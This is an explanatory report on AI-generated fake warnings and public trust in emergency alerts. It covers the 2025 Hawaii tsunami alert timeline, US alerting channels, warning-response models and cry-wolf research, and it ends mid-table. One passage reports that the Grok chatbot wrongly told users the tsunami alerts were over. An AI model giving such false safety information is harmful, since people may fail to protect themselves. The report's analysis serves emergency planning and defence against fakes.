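# Synthetic false alarms and trust in emergency warnings

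## How public warnings reach people and where a fake can enter

A public warning is a message from a public body that tells people about a danger and, usually, what to do about it. The bodies with the legal power to send warnings are called alerting authorities, and are typically weather services, counties and civil defence commands. They use official channels, meaning systems that carry only their messages: broadcast alerts, phone alerts, official apps and sirens. A warning saves lives only if people believe it and act in time, but many look for confirmation first.

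A synthetic false alarm is a false sign of danger made or altered with AI, such as an invented evacuation notice or a video of a flood that never happened. It can do immediate harm, for instance by sending people onto the roads for no reason. It may also do harm later if it makes people slower, or less likely, to act on the next real warning.

### The Hawaii tsunami warning of July 2025

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaiian time on 29 July 2025, an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Eight minutes later the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, a US weather service office in Honolulu, put Hawaii under a tsunami watch, meaning its staff did not yet know whether a dangerous wave was coming. The centre sent bulletins to the state's emergency managers, raising its magnitude estimate from 8.0 in the first to 8.8 in later ones (Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, 2025). At 2:03 p.m. a deep-ocean sensor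 registered a 0.9-metre wave. At 2:43 p.m. the centre raised the watch to a warning, with the first wave due at 7:17 p.m.

That step activated the public alert channels. The Washington State Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026) explains that US practice is to reserve phone alerts, broadcast interruptions and sirens for tsunami warnings. However, the Honolulu timeline also includes a broadcast alert at the watch stage.

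In the United States, an authority can send an alert through several channels at once using the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. IPAWS authenticates and validates the alert, then distributes it to broadcasters, phone carriers, weather radio and internet services, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The alert uses the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard data format that can include extras such as map coordinates. A CAP message can also carry a digital signature, which lets a receiver check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it.

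The Emergency Alert System (EAS) interrupts radio and television broadcasts. Stations receive alerts from IPAWS over the internet, but they also use an older relay. Each station listens to other stations for a burst of tones that encodes the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. If the area matches its own settings, it broadcasts the alert, and the next station picks it up. In *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasters and phone carriers, declined to phase out this relay because it gives alerts a second path.

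Carriers receive Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) from IPAWS and generally send them to mobile phones by cell broadcast. Chosen masts transmit one message of up to 360 characters to every capable phone in range, with no need for phone numbers or sign-up. New Zealand's Emergency Mobile Alert works in much the same way. *M8.8 Kamchatka earthquake and tsunami* (2025), from the country's emergency management agency, NEMA, says that one phone in a household may receive an alert when another doesn't if they connect to different masts.

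A resident of Honolulu could have heard about the wave from any of these, at quite different times. McCreery, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *29 July 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami*, give the order of events:

| Time | Channel | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | EAS | Tsunami watch |
| 1:37 p.m. | HNL Alert and official social media | Prepare to act, look up your zone |
| 2:43 p.m. | EAS and WEA | Tsunami warning |
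| 2:47 p.m. | Local public messaging by the city | Evacuate; link to a map; stay off the road if outside the zone |
| 3:22 p.m. | EAS and WEA | Statewide alert |
| 3:25 p.m. | Sirens, then hourly | Sound only |

HNL Alert, the city's own service, sends texts, emails and app notifications only to people who have signed up (City and County of Honolulu, 2026). The city's practical advice, such as climbing a tall building instead of driving, therefore went out on channels that reach fewer people than WEA. City officials later concluded that the statewide alerts had reduced the spread of their local guidance, and the Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *Tsunami Warning* (2025) recommends that the city write the phone alerts itself next time.

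The sirens sounded 42 minutes after the warning, and such gaps are common. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025) relays one resident's account of a warning on Kodiak Island, Alaska, where the sirens started more than ten minutes after the phone alert. During such a gap, people who have received an alert but hear no sirens may reasonably wonder which to believe.

Social media was the last and least orderly link. Official accounts posted there, but their posts appeared in the same feeds as everyone else's. Beaty (2025) writes in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* that AI-generated videos of giant waves were circulating within minutes of the alerts, and that Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly told users the alerts were over. People may have been unable to check the state emergency agency's website, which was apparently down at 3:30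 p.m. and working again by 4:28 p.m., according to Aloha State Daily's running news log, *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025).

Waves arrived shortly after 7 p.m. Nobody died in the evacuation, but 92% of vehicle traffic on Oʻahu during that time was unnecessary, according to the city's review (Civil Beat, 2026). Many drivers did not know whether they were in a danger zone (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response*, 2026).

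### False alarms, missed events and near misses

A false alarm is a warning that the announced danger does not follow, whatever the reason. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings issued that turn out this way. Take an invented county that sent ten warnings in a year:

| No. | Warning | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flash flood | River flooded two streets | Hit |
| 2 | Tornado | No tornado formed | False alarm |
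| 3 | Tornado | Tornado crossed the warned area | Hit |
| 4 | Tsunami | Sea level barely moved | False alarm |
| 5 | Wildfire | Wind turned, fire stopped short of the evacuation zone | False alarm |
| 6 | Tornado | No tornado formed | False alarm |
| 7 | Flash flood | Rain fell in the next county | False alarm |
| 8 | Wildfire | Fire burned homes in the zone | Hit |
| 9 | Chemical leak | Operator sent a drill message as a live alert | False alarm |
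| 10 | Flash flood | Creek covered a main road | Hit |

Six of the ten were false alarms, so the false alarm ratio is 60%. Suppose two more floods came with no warning. One drowned a driver, which makes it a missed event. The other crossed an empty road and hurt nobody. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for warning agencies, calls this a near miss, meaning a dangerous event that no authority warned of and that happened to hurt nobody. Many people would also call the wildfire that stopped short a near miss, and PrepareCenter acknowledges that the public mixes up the terms.

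The missed floods lower the probability of detection, which is the share of events that a warning covered (here four of six, or 67%), but they do not affect the false alarm ratio. A forecaster who warns on weaker evidence catches more events but also raises more false alarms, so a low false alarm ratio does not prove that a warning service is good. US forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the weather service had met its target for the false alarm ratio in nine of twelve years while consistently missing its target for detection.

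The July tsunami is hard to place in such a table. The forecast was for waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours, according to an opinion piece in Civil Beat (2025). At Kahului on Maui, the gauge reached 1.74 metres (5.7 feet) above normal sea level. US practice calls for a warning at 3 feet, so by that standard the warning was a hit. But the same bulletin reported only 0.33 metres at Honolulu, where people had sat in traffic for an hour, and many of them probably remember the warning as a false alarm. PrepareCenter objects to judging warnings this way. A warning states a risk, so an uneventful night does not prove it wrong, just as a house that never burns does not prove that insuring it was a mistake. That reasoning is sound, but it does not show how the people who sat in traffic will respond to the next warning.

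The cry-wolf effect is a fall in response to later warnings caused by earlier false alarms. The Washington analysts treat it as a real danger of alerting too widely. Evidence of how people respond to later warnings is needed to show whether the effect occurs and how strong it is, since a high false alarm ratio does not establish either.

An agency's false alarm ratio covers only the warnings that the agency issued, so it leaves out fakes. If residents of the hypothetical county also received two fakes and took them for county warnings, the official ratio would stay at 60%, but eight of the twelve warnings they received, or 67%, would have been false alarms.

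### Where a fake enters

**Channel intrusion** is a false alert that someone sends through the official channel itself, by breaking into it or imitating its signal. It long predates generative AI. The FCC's examples go back to 2013, when hackers broadcast a hoax about a zombie attack, and include a false "radiological hazard" alert that reached cable subscribers. In 2025 intruders took over the equipment of several radio stations and played EAS tones along with a racist song, and such attacks continued into 2026. The zombie hoax and the song probably led few listeners to evacuate. With generative AI, an intruder can follow the tones with a calm, realistic voice that names the right river and roads, and can prepare it in minutes for very little money. A realistic voice does not help the intruder get into the station, however. The FCC blames poorly secured equipment that outsiders could reach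 remotely, and its remedies begin with changing default passwords. AI tools that search for weak equipment could also lower the cost of breaking in, which was already low. Receivers that check signatures block a forged alert no matter how good the voice is.

An **imitation alert** looks official but spreads outside the official channel, usually on social media or in group chats. AI saves the forger more work here. Copying an agency's layout and tone used to take some skill, and mistakes in grammar or place names often exposed the fake. *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (Bureau of AI, 2026) describes an advisory with state seals, agency identifiers and an invented signature. With AI, the forger can also produce a version for every county, in several languages. But a picture of a phone alert does not make phones sound the alert tone,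 and it reaches people only if others share it. Readers can also compare it with the official source, if that source is online.

**Fabricated disaster evidence** is a fake image, video or report of damage or danger, like the wave videos of July 2025. It isn't presented as a warning and can't change a tide gauge reading, but it matters because people who receive a warning often look for signs that it is true before they move. Ten years ago, someone who wanted a frightening wave video had to find old footage and give it a false caption. Now a short prompt produces a new video that matches the day's event and has no earlier copy for a checker to find. AI plays a smaller part in how these fakes spread. Beaty cites a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), done before the current tools existed, in which false news on Twitter reached people up to six times faster than accurate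 reports.

Hoaxers can also send fabricated evidence to the authorities. They have long made "swatting" calls, in which they report an invented emergency to draw a large police response. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that they now increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. If an alerting authority believed such a call, it could send a genuine alert about a danger that does not exist.

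Officials can issue a false warning by **honest error**, without any forger. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a jet of high winds might strike, and published it although it was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes the case and adds that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, while experts think the practice is already widespread. Private services make similar mistakes. *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reports that police in Waco, Texas, had to correct an AI-generated alert that mistook a training exercise for the shooting of an officer. Officials also made errors before they had chatbots, and Hawaii's mistaken missile alert of January 2018 is a famous example. A chatbot makes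 a guess look like a forecaster's work, and does so too quickly to leave much time for checking. Verifying signatures doesn't catch these errors, because the sender is who the message claims. The remedy is the same as before chatbots, which is to have a competent person read the message before it goes out.

### What a fake could do to the next warning

According to the research review in the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), people almost always delay taking protective action after receiving an alert. Part of that delay is milling, when people check the warning with others and with other sources. Fakes might lengthen milling, because people would have more to check and less of it would be reliable. They might also lead some people to dismiss the warning altogether. Beaty expects both effects, arguing that people who know fakes exist find it easier to dismiss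 real evidence. The argument is plausible but doesn't rest on measurements.

Visible signs of distrust are a poor measure of how far people trust emergency warnings. In November 2026 a routine federal alert test fed doomsday rumours online, and Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, quotes emergency managers who fear for public trust. She also quotes Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, who cautions against treating viral posts as evidence that public belief has changed. To judge whether trust has changed, one would have to know what people did when a real warning came and how long they took.

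How much a delay matters depends on the hazard. Oʻahu had four and a half hours between the tsunami warning and the expected first wave, so ten more minutes of checking would have made little difference to most people. For a tsunami that starts near the islands, the city expects to have less than 30 minutes, and ten minutes of checking would use more than a third of that time.

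## How people decide whether to act on a warning

Sociologists have studied what happens between receiving a warning and acting on it since the 1950s. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviews more than 200 studies and arranges their findings as a sequence in which a person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, sees that it applies to them, decides what to do, and acts.

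Any of these steps can fail. Some people are out of range of the siren. Others hear "flood" and picture ankle-deep water when the forecaster means a wall of water. Some believe the warning but think it is for somebody else. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) found that more than a quarter of surveyed people who received flood alerts on their phones in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013 did not think the message was meant for them. Someone who has decided to leave may still stay to look for a missing pet.

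The order of the steps is not fixed. Mileti and Sorensen imagine a teenager who evacuates to get a day off school, and an older woman who goes only because her daughter insists. Neither needs to believe the warning. They caution that, as far as they knew, no single study had tested their whole model. The sequence is still useful in discussions of fake warnings, which tend to focus on belief alone, because it shows that a warning everyone believes can fail at the next step.

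### The Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, write that the process of deciding whether to act can start with a warning, a sign in the surroundings such as a funnel cloud, or the behaviour of other people, such as neighbours packing their cars. These affect only people who are exposed to them, pay attention to them and understand them. In Saragosa, Texas, tornado warnings on an English-language radio station did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

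The information people take in then shapes their beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions, and the authorities and others involved. People judge a threat mainly by the death, injury, damage and disruption they expect from it. They compare actions by how well they work and how much money, time, effort and skill they require. They judge an authority by its expertise, its trustworthiness and its responsibility for protecting them.

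With these beliefs, a person works through five questions:

| Question | What people use to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is there a real threat? | The warning, their surroundings and other people's behaviour, weighed against a strong tendency to assume that things are normal |
| Do I need to protect myself? | How likely, how bad and how soon the effects on them would be |
| What could I do? | Their own knowledge, what the neighbours are doing, the news, and instructions in the warning |
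| What is the best option? | How well each option works and what it costs, compared with carrying on as usual |
| Do I have to do it now? | How much time they think is left, and how much acting would disrupt |

Anyone who can't answer one of these questions with a clear yes or no may stop to look for information, if they think there is time. They work out what they need to know, where to get it and whether they need it now. They treat what they find as a new message or sign and start the process again. If the information is vague or contradicts the warning, they may keep repeating the process until it is too late to act.

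Not everyone takes every step. An extremely credible source can sometimes get people to leave at once without any explanation. People who decide to leave do not always go, because some have no car and families seldom leave until they have found each other or agreed where to meet.

The evidence for the model is uneven. Most studies find that people who expect worse effects are more likely to evacuate. But the model also predicts that some beliefs influence behaviour only by changing other beliefs, and the few studies that tested this found it only partly true. Lindell and Perry acknowledge that other parts of the model are largely untested.

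### Why people check, and for how long

People check even warnings that they trust, because a short message seldom answers all five questions, so milling is not necessarily a sign of distrust. Mileti and Sorensen found that people check more when they feel personally at risk and when they have more time. They check less when the warning is specific, when they have heard it several times, and when they know the hazard.

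In February 2017, officials feared that the emergency spillway at California's Oroville Dam would fail, and told people downstream to leave. The flood never came, so this was a false alarm. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, surveyed residents by post. Among those who had received a warning, 91% near the dam and 93% farther downstream contacted other people for more information before acting. About two-thirds of respondents evacuated, so most of those who sought more information must have left.

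Near the Oroville dam in 2017, 64% of the people warned made mobile phone calls to find out more, 36% talked to someone face to face and only 16% used social media. *Developing a Community App for Disaster Actions* (Goodrich, Liu and colleagues, 2023) says that people now generally mill (seek more information before acting) on social media. The Oroville figures do not support that, although they come from small towns and countryside, and habits may have changed since then. This matters because, if someone checks a warning by phoning her sister, a fake on social media will delay her only if the sister has seen it.

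There is little data on how long milling takes. Lindell and Perry knew of no research that had measured it, and Goodrich and colleagues give a range of minutes to hours, which is too wide to plan with. Milling begins quickly, though. About a third of the people surveyed in Boulder were checking local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes of it.

Checking a warning overlaps with other preparations. Near Oroville, 68% of the people warned packed, 47% secured their homes and 38% gathered their families. One person can pack while another makes calls, so the time between warning and departure overstates the delay that checking causes. People near the dam would have had about an hour before the water arrived, while those downstream would have had several hours. Yet both groups did much the same things before leaving, which suggests that many people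 do not adjust their preparations to the time available.

A good message shortens milling by answering people's questions in advance. Many warning writers use a checklist of five elements: source, hazard, location, guidance and time. According to *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti and the Future of Public Alert and Warning Research*, some of them call it the "Mileti Model". Bean and colleagues tested the elements by removing one at a time from a warning and measuring how inclined participants were to mill before acting. The table gives the share who scored above the median:

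| Version of the message | Participants with a high inclination to mill |
|---|---|
| All five elements | 46% |
| Without guidance | 66% |
| Without the hazard | 50% |
| Without the location | 50% |
| Without the source | 40% |
| Without the time | 40% |

Guidance made the most difference. Without it, people did not know what to do and wanted to find out. More surprisingly, leaving out the source did not increase milling at all. However, the experiment measured stated intentions, and the participants had little reason to suspect a forgery. In the focus groups, one participant reacted to a long test warning from the Denver police by thinking that they "got hacked or something". A recognisable source probably matters more to people who have forgeries in mind.

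Longer messages also help. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. A link may also save time. In Boulder, people whose messages contained a link began avoiding flood areas sooner, though the survey can't show that the link was the reason.

A forger can copy all of these features. If a fake alert includes the county, the road, the deadline and the nearest shelter, readers have as few unanswered questions as they would with a real one, so they are less likely to do the checking that might expose it.

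### Panic and underreaction

Disaster research gives little reason to expect that fake alerts will cause mass panic, although this is a common fear. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, argued from the 1950s onwards that panic is rare, and later reviews agree with him. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that people panic only when they are in a closed space, face an immediate and clear threat of death, and can't all get through the exits in time. Lindell and Perry add that people respond badly to disasters more often because of poor information than because of poor thinking.

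Underreaction is much more common. About a third of respondents at Oroville stayed despite a warning that a major dam's spillway might fail. Of those who stayed near the dam, 45% said they were not in a low-lying area, and many were probably right, since the survey included some homes on high ground. But 12% of this group, and 26% of those who stayed farther downstream, did not think there would be a flood.

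A forged evacuation notice rarely creates the conditions for panic, because most people who read it will be at home or at work, with some time to think and more than one way out. A realistic AI video can make death seem closer, but people can still leave. A fake report of a gunman sent to people in a packed nightclub comes much closer to creating those conditions, so the fear of panic is reasonable there.

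People who flee from a forged warning are usually responding sensibly to false information. True information about another place can also mislead people into leaving. During the SCU Fire in California in 2020, according to Goodrich and colleagues, people in San Jose read posts about evacuations in Stanislaus County, on the far side of the mountains, and concluded that they had to leave too. Such mistakes can still do a lot of harm. In July 2025, drivers jammed Oʻahu's roads as a tsunami approached. Such a jam doesn't require panic, and a forged warning could cause one when no tsunami is coming.

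Mileti and Sorensen report that emergency managers have held back warnings partly because they feared causing panic. An official who thinks that fakes have put the public on edge might hesitate in the same way, which would leave people less time to act.

### Where fakes act on the decision

A fake warning can lead people to act needlessly, lengthen milling (the time people spend seeking confirmation before they act) over a real warning, or crowd out the real message. The most likely effect depends on how the fake reaches people.

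Channel intrusion is the most direct way to trigger needless action. The alert tone gets people's attention, and many listeners will assume the threat is real because the message comes through the official channel. Milling is then a useful defence, because someone who hears an evacuation order on one radio station and finds nothing on television, on their phone or outside the window has good reason to wait. Once the intrusion becomes known, though, people have a specific reason to doubt the next alert on that channel.

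An imitation alert often comes from a friend or relative, and people are used to hearing about danger that way. In the emergencies that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed, a median of 38% of the people warned got their first warning informally, for example from a neighbour. Near Oroville, 37% did, even though many people there had mobile phones. Telling people to ignore all unofficial warnings would therefore be bad advice.

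An imitation alert sent during a real emergency can do harm even after people have accepted that the danger exists. Suppose the county orders zone A to leave by the north road, and a forged graphic says zone B and the south road. Residents of both zones have to work out which message is right, and Lindell and Perry identify conflicting messages as one reason people search for more information. The county can limit the harm by repeating its own message often, which helps people focus on the official version.

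Fabricated evidence of a disaster can strengthen or weaken people's belief that they are in danger. A fake video of a huge wave, posted during a real tsunami warning, supports the warning and may get some people moving sooner. If viewers then learn that the video is fake, they may wonder whether the warning was false too. The problem is probably worst for hazards that people can't see or smell, such as radiation and some toxic chemicals. Someone near a river can check for flooding by looking at the water, but people have to rely on reports to know about these hazards.

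Fake warnings can draw attention away from a real one before people have begun to weigh it. A phone alert is hard to miss because it makes a loud sound. The detailed advice that follows, such as evacuation maps and routes, is easier to miss because people often look for it on social media and on websites that may be overloaded. People who call the authorities to ask about a fake also tie up phone lines that others need.

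Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting on a warning, offers the least protection when officials themselves send a false warning in good faith, for instance after a hoax call. A resident who checks the county's website will find the same false warning there.

### How much time there is for checking

In a hypothetical case, a tornado will reach a neighbourhood 13 minutes after the warning goes out, and most residents need 5 minutes to get to a shelter. That leaves them 8 minutes to check the warning. Some residents have less time, such as a man who sees the warning 3 minutes late because he left his phone in another room, or a woman who walks slowly and needs 10 minutes to reach the shelter.

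| Time spent checking | Most residents | Man who sees the warning 3 minutes late | Woman who needs 10 minutes to reach shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes to spare | 1 minute to spare | 1 minute late |
| 8 minutes | Arrive just as the tornado does | 3 minutes late | 5 minutes late |
| 12 minutes | 4 minutes late | 7 minutes late | 9 minutes late |

Anyone who is late will be outdoors when the tornado arrives and may not survive. With 4 minutes of checking, only the woman who walks slowly is late. With 8 minutes, the man is late too, and the others arrive just in time. With 12 minutes, everyone is late.

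The extra delay from a fake therefore matters most to people who already have little time to spare. Suppose that ten residents see the warning at once and need 5 minutes to reach the shelter. The quickest resident spends 1 minute checking the warning, the next spends 2, and so on up to 10. The two who check for 9 and 10 minutes arrive late. If fakes add 2 minutes to everyone's checking, the number who arrive late doubles to four, while the other six still arrive in time.

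Real tornado warnings often leave less time than this. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) gives an average of 8 to 10 minutes between warning and touchdown for 2016 to 2020. With 9 minutes, most residents in the example would have 4 minutes to check the warning, and the woman who walks slowly could not reach the shelter even if she left at once. Socially isolated people may be at particular risk, since the National Academies report that they are more likely to respond late or not at all.

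The simplest way to save time is to go to the shelter first and check the warning there. If the warning is false, people lose a few minutes in a basement. The same advice is harder to give about an evacuation, where acting first may mean hours in traffic and a night away from home.

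## What research has found about the cry-wolf effect

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. If each one made people much less willing to respond, hardly anyone in tornado-prone areas would still take shelter, so an ordinary false alarm can't have a very large effect. It is harder to say whether the effect is small or absent. In experiments, people respond somewhat less to a warning after many false alarms. Outside the laboratory, some researchers have found the same and others have found no effect.

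### Laboratory experiments

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory for his book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He told volunteers to expect a painful shock and then cancelled it. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. His volunteers had something to fear, which is rare in this kind of research. But people who lose trust in a warning do not always ignore it.

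In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied decisions as well as trust. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. LeClerc (2014) gives details of what appears to be the same experiment in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. It used 60 nights of forecasts, and the analysis included 354 psychology students.

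Salting cost $1,000 in play money. A freeze on an unsalted road cost $5,000. If the chance of freezing was 20%, leaving the road alone would cost $1,000 on average (20% of $5,000), the same as salting, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance was higher than that. Most participants also got advice from a computer program. For some of them the program advised salting if there was at least a 10% chance of freezing, and for others it used a threshold of 20%, 30% or 40%. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more freezes:

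| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice did not affect what participants did. As false alarms became rarer, trust rose by only about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, while compliance rose at first and then fell. Participants with the 40% threshold received the fewest false alarms, but the advice did not influence them, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

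LeClerc also compared two ways to improve the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed more than a third of the false alarms but had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. Keeping the 20% threshold and showing participants the chance of freezing raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice every time would have cost $920. Someone who reads "salt the roads, 25% chance of freezing" is not surprised when the night stays mild, and can see that the risk is lower than on a night with a 50% chance.

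The stakes were a few dollars of prize money, and the participants were 19 years old on average. In every group, between 53% and 68% of the warnings were false, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a very unreliable service became very reliable.

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) tested a wider gap on 2,000 UK residents. Each participant played ten "seasons". They started each season with 500 points and saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more. They then stated how much they would pay for protection. Participants without protection lost all 500 points if extreme weather occurred.

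For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts and another saw forecasts that exaggerated the risk. About 28% of the first group's warnings were false alarms, compared with about 57% of the second group's. In the tenth season everyone got an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups had to come from the earlier seasons. When that forecast carried a warning, the accurate group offered 330 points on average and the false-alarm group offered 305, or 8% less. The researchers call this a small effect. It is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped almost completely.

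The odds in the game would have justified a much bigger drop. Extreme weather followed about 72% of warnings in the accurate group and 43% in the false-alarm group. A participant who knew this and cared only about average winnings would have offered around 360 points in the first group and 215 in the second. The actual difference between the groups' offers was less than a fifth of that. Participants seem to have relied mainly on the probability they were shown, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that it influenced offers more than the history of false alarms did.

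However, the effect lasted, as false alarms in the first three seasons lowered the final offer about as much as false alarms in the three seasons just before it. A third group, whose forecasts had missed many extreme seasons, offered more than the accurate group both with a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points, compared with 170). An agency that suppresses doubtful warnings to protect its credibility would therefore change behaviour in another way, by teaching people that they may be in danger even when there is no warning.

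Neither experiment measured how long people took to respond, which is a serious omission for tornado warnings. Most research would count a resident as fully compliant if they always took shelter, even if they did so four minutes later than before. LeClerc's review of earlier work includes studies of machine alarms in which people reacted more slowly the less often an alarm was right.

### Evacuating for nothing

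In 1996, residents of the South Carolina coast evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied the repeat response, and their study is still one of the best-known field tests of the cry-wolf effect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, list it among several studies in which false alarms did not significantly affect later evacuation decisions. According to LeClerc, the people Dow and Cutter studied felt that official warnings did not account for their own situation, more than they resented false alarms. He also cites a 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations, in which most people who had left unnecessarily were willing to leave again.

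LeClerc acknowledges that some residents mention false alarms when they explain why they stayed. This is weak evidence of an effect, since someone who was never going to leave, because of a dog or a bad back, can easily give the last false alarm as the reason.

Bertha and Fran are also a mild test of the cry-wolf effect. Both hurricanes were real and hit the neighbouring state, so anyone who watched the news could see why officials had ordered people to evacuate. One unnecessary evacuation is also far fewer false alarms than the dozens in the road-salting game. The study is good evidence that people tolerate a false alarm when the storm hits nearby, but it provides little evidence about how they respond when warnings fail repeatedly for no visible reason.

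### Tornado deaths and false alarm ratios

Researchers have far more false alarms to study for tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined whether US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed or injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding other measured factors constant.

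Simmons and Sutter found that when an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries were 14% to 32% higher. (If the ratios follow a bell curve, about one area in six is at least one standard deviation above the average.) The result held when they calculated the ratio over larger or smaller areas and over different periods. They also estimate that the fall in the national ratio during those years reduced tornado deaths by 4% to 11%.

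The great advantage of this study is that it counts people who were killed or hurt, which no survey can match. But it has no data on how anyone responded to a warning, and Trainor and colleagues note that Simmons and Sutter themselves describe their evidence as indirect. Something else that is more common where false alarms are common might have caused the deaths.

Local television is a possible example. *Broadcast Meteorology and Tornado Fatalities* (Simmons and Sutter, 2012) found that casualties differ systematically between US television markets, and that these markets explain the geography of casualties better than other ways of dividing the map. If stations in some regions cover storms badly, and those regions also have many false alarms, a regression that leaves out the stations would wrongly attribute some of the deaths to false alarms. The paper does not show that this happened,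 but it does show that where people live affects their risk in ways that are easy to miss.

Individual disasters can't settle whether false alarms lead to deaths. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Alabama forecaster James Spann, who has no doubt that they did around Birmingham in 2011, where almost 80% of warnings had been false. He may be right, but the national false alarm rate was only a few points lower, so the rate alone hardly explains why Birmingham did worse than other places.

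### Surveys of trust and behaviour

The theory behind the cry-wolf effect is that people notice false alarms, lose trust in whoever sends the warnings, and then respond less. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) tested this theory in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, using a large regional survey about tornado warnings. People who thought the system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with the weather service's records and found that local experience partly explained why some people thought the system was unreliable.

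This supports every step in the chain, but two of the steps rely on what people said about themselves at a single point in time. Someone who dislikes the weather service, or the government in general, may rate its accuracy low for that reason, so that distrust leads to the perceived errors. And because it takes no effort to say what one would do in a hypothetical tornado, the answers may not match what people do in a real one.

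Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, most of them with a confirmed tornado. They telephoned households in the affected areas within about a month of each event and completed 804 interviews. They also looked up each county's false alarm ratio for the three years up to the event, and asked people to rate how common false alarms were in their area.

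The rating had no significant link with what people did, but the actual ratio did. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have acted. A ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting, where odds are the number of people who act for each one who doesn't. If 70 out of 100 people would act in one county, roughly 66 would act in another with ten more false alarms per hundred warnings.

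The link was strongest for taking shelter. For the same ten points, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by almost 40%, while the odds of looking for information or protecting property fell by about a quarter. False alarms may therefore discourage people from going to the basement more than from turning on the television, which fits the idea that people who have lost some trust check a warning before acting on it.

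The researchers call this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarm ratios and protective behaviour, and urge significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11% of the landline numbers they called led to an interview, and nearly a third of those who answered were over 65. Everyone in the same county has the same false alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. These come from places as different as the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, which also differ in many other ways.

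Lim and colleagues ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a region with many tornadoes. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received was linked to whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought warnings were accurate. One possible explanation for both findings is that people who follow the weather closely have seen more false alarms, know more about what forecasters can do, and take storms more seriously.

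### Why the results differ

These studies are often cited as votes for or against the cry-wolf effect, although they did not measure the same thing:

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Effect of more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Set by the experimenters | Decisions in a game | Mixed; worst decisions with the most false alarms |
| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Set by the experimenters | Offers in a game | Small fall |
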